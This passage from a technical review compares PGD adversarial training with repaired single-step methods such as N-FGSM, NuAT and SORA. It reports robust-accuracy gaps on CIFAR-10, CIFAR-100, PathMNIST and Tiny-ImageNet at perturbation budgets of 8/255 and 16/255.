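At ε = 8/255, the gap between PGD training and repaired single-step training depends on the repair and the data. On CIFAR-10 in the FastAT Benchmark, PGD training with averaged weights beats NuAT by 0.4 points and N-FGSM by 2.7 points. In *SORA*'s tests with a PreActResNet-18, ten-step PGD training beats N-FGSM by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points on CIFAR-100. On PathMNIST, ten-step PGD training beats SORA by 15 points.

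Pan's method matches the benchmark's PGD training on CIFAR-10 and beats it by 0.25 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.70 points on Tiny-ImageNet, in about half the time. But the PGD runs didn't use Pan's extra penalties, so the comparison shows that the whole method is competitive but doesn't show that one gradient step produces training examples as useful as those from PGD.

Neither 2026 comparison includes PGD training above ε = 8/255, so there is less evidence at larger ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ten-step PGD training reached 33.24% accuracy under PGD at 16/255, about 4 percentage points more than N-FGSM in the newer tests. The schedules and attacks differ, so this gap is only a rough estimate.

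Two-step PGD training is a useful middle option at 8/255. It reached 40.84% accuracy on PathMNIST, higher than any single-step method on the same network. But it was slightly less robust than N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and it too can collapse at 16/255.
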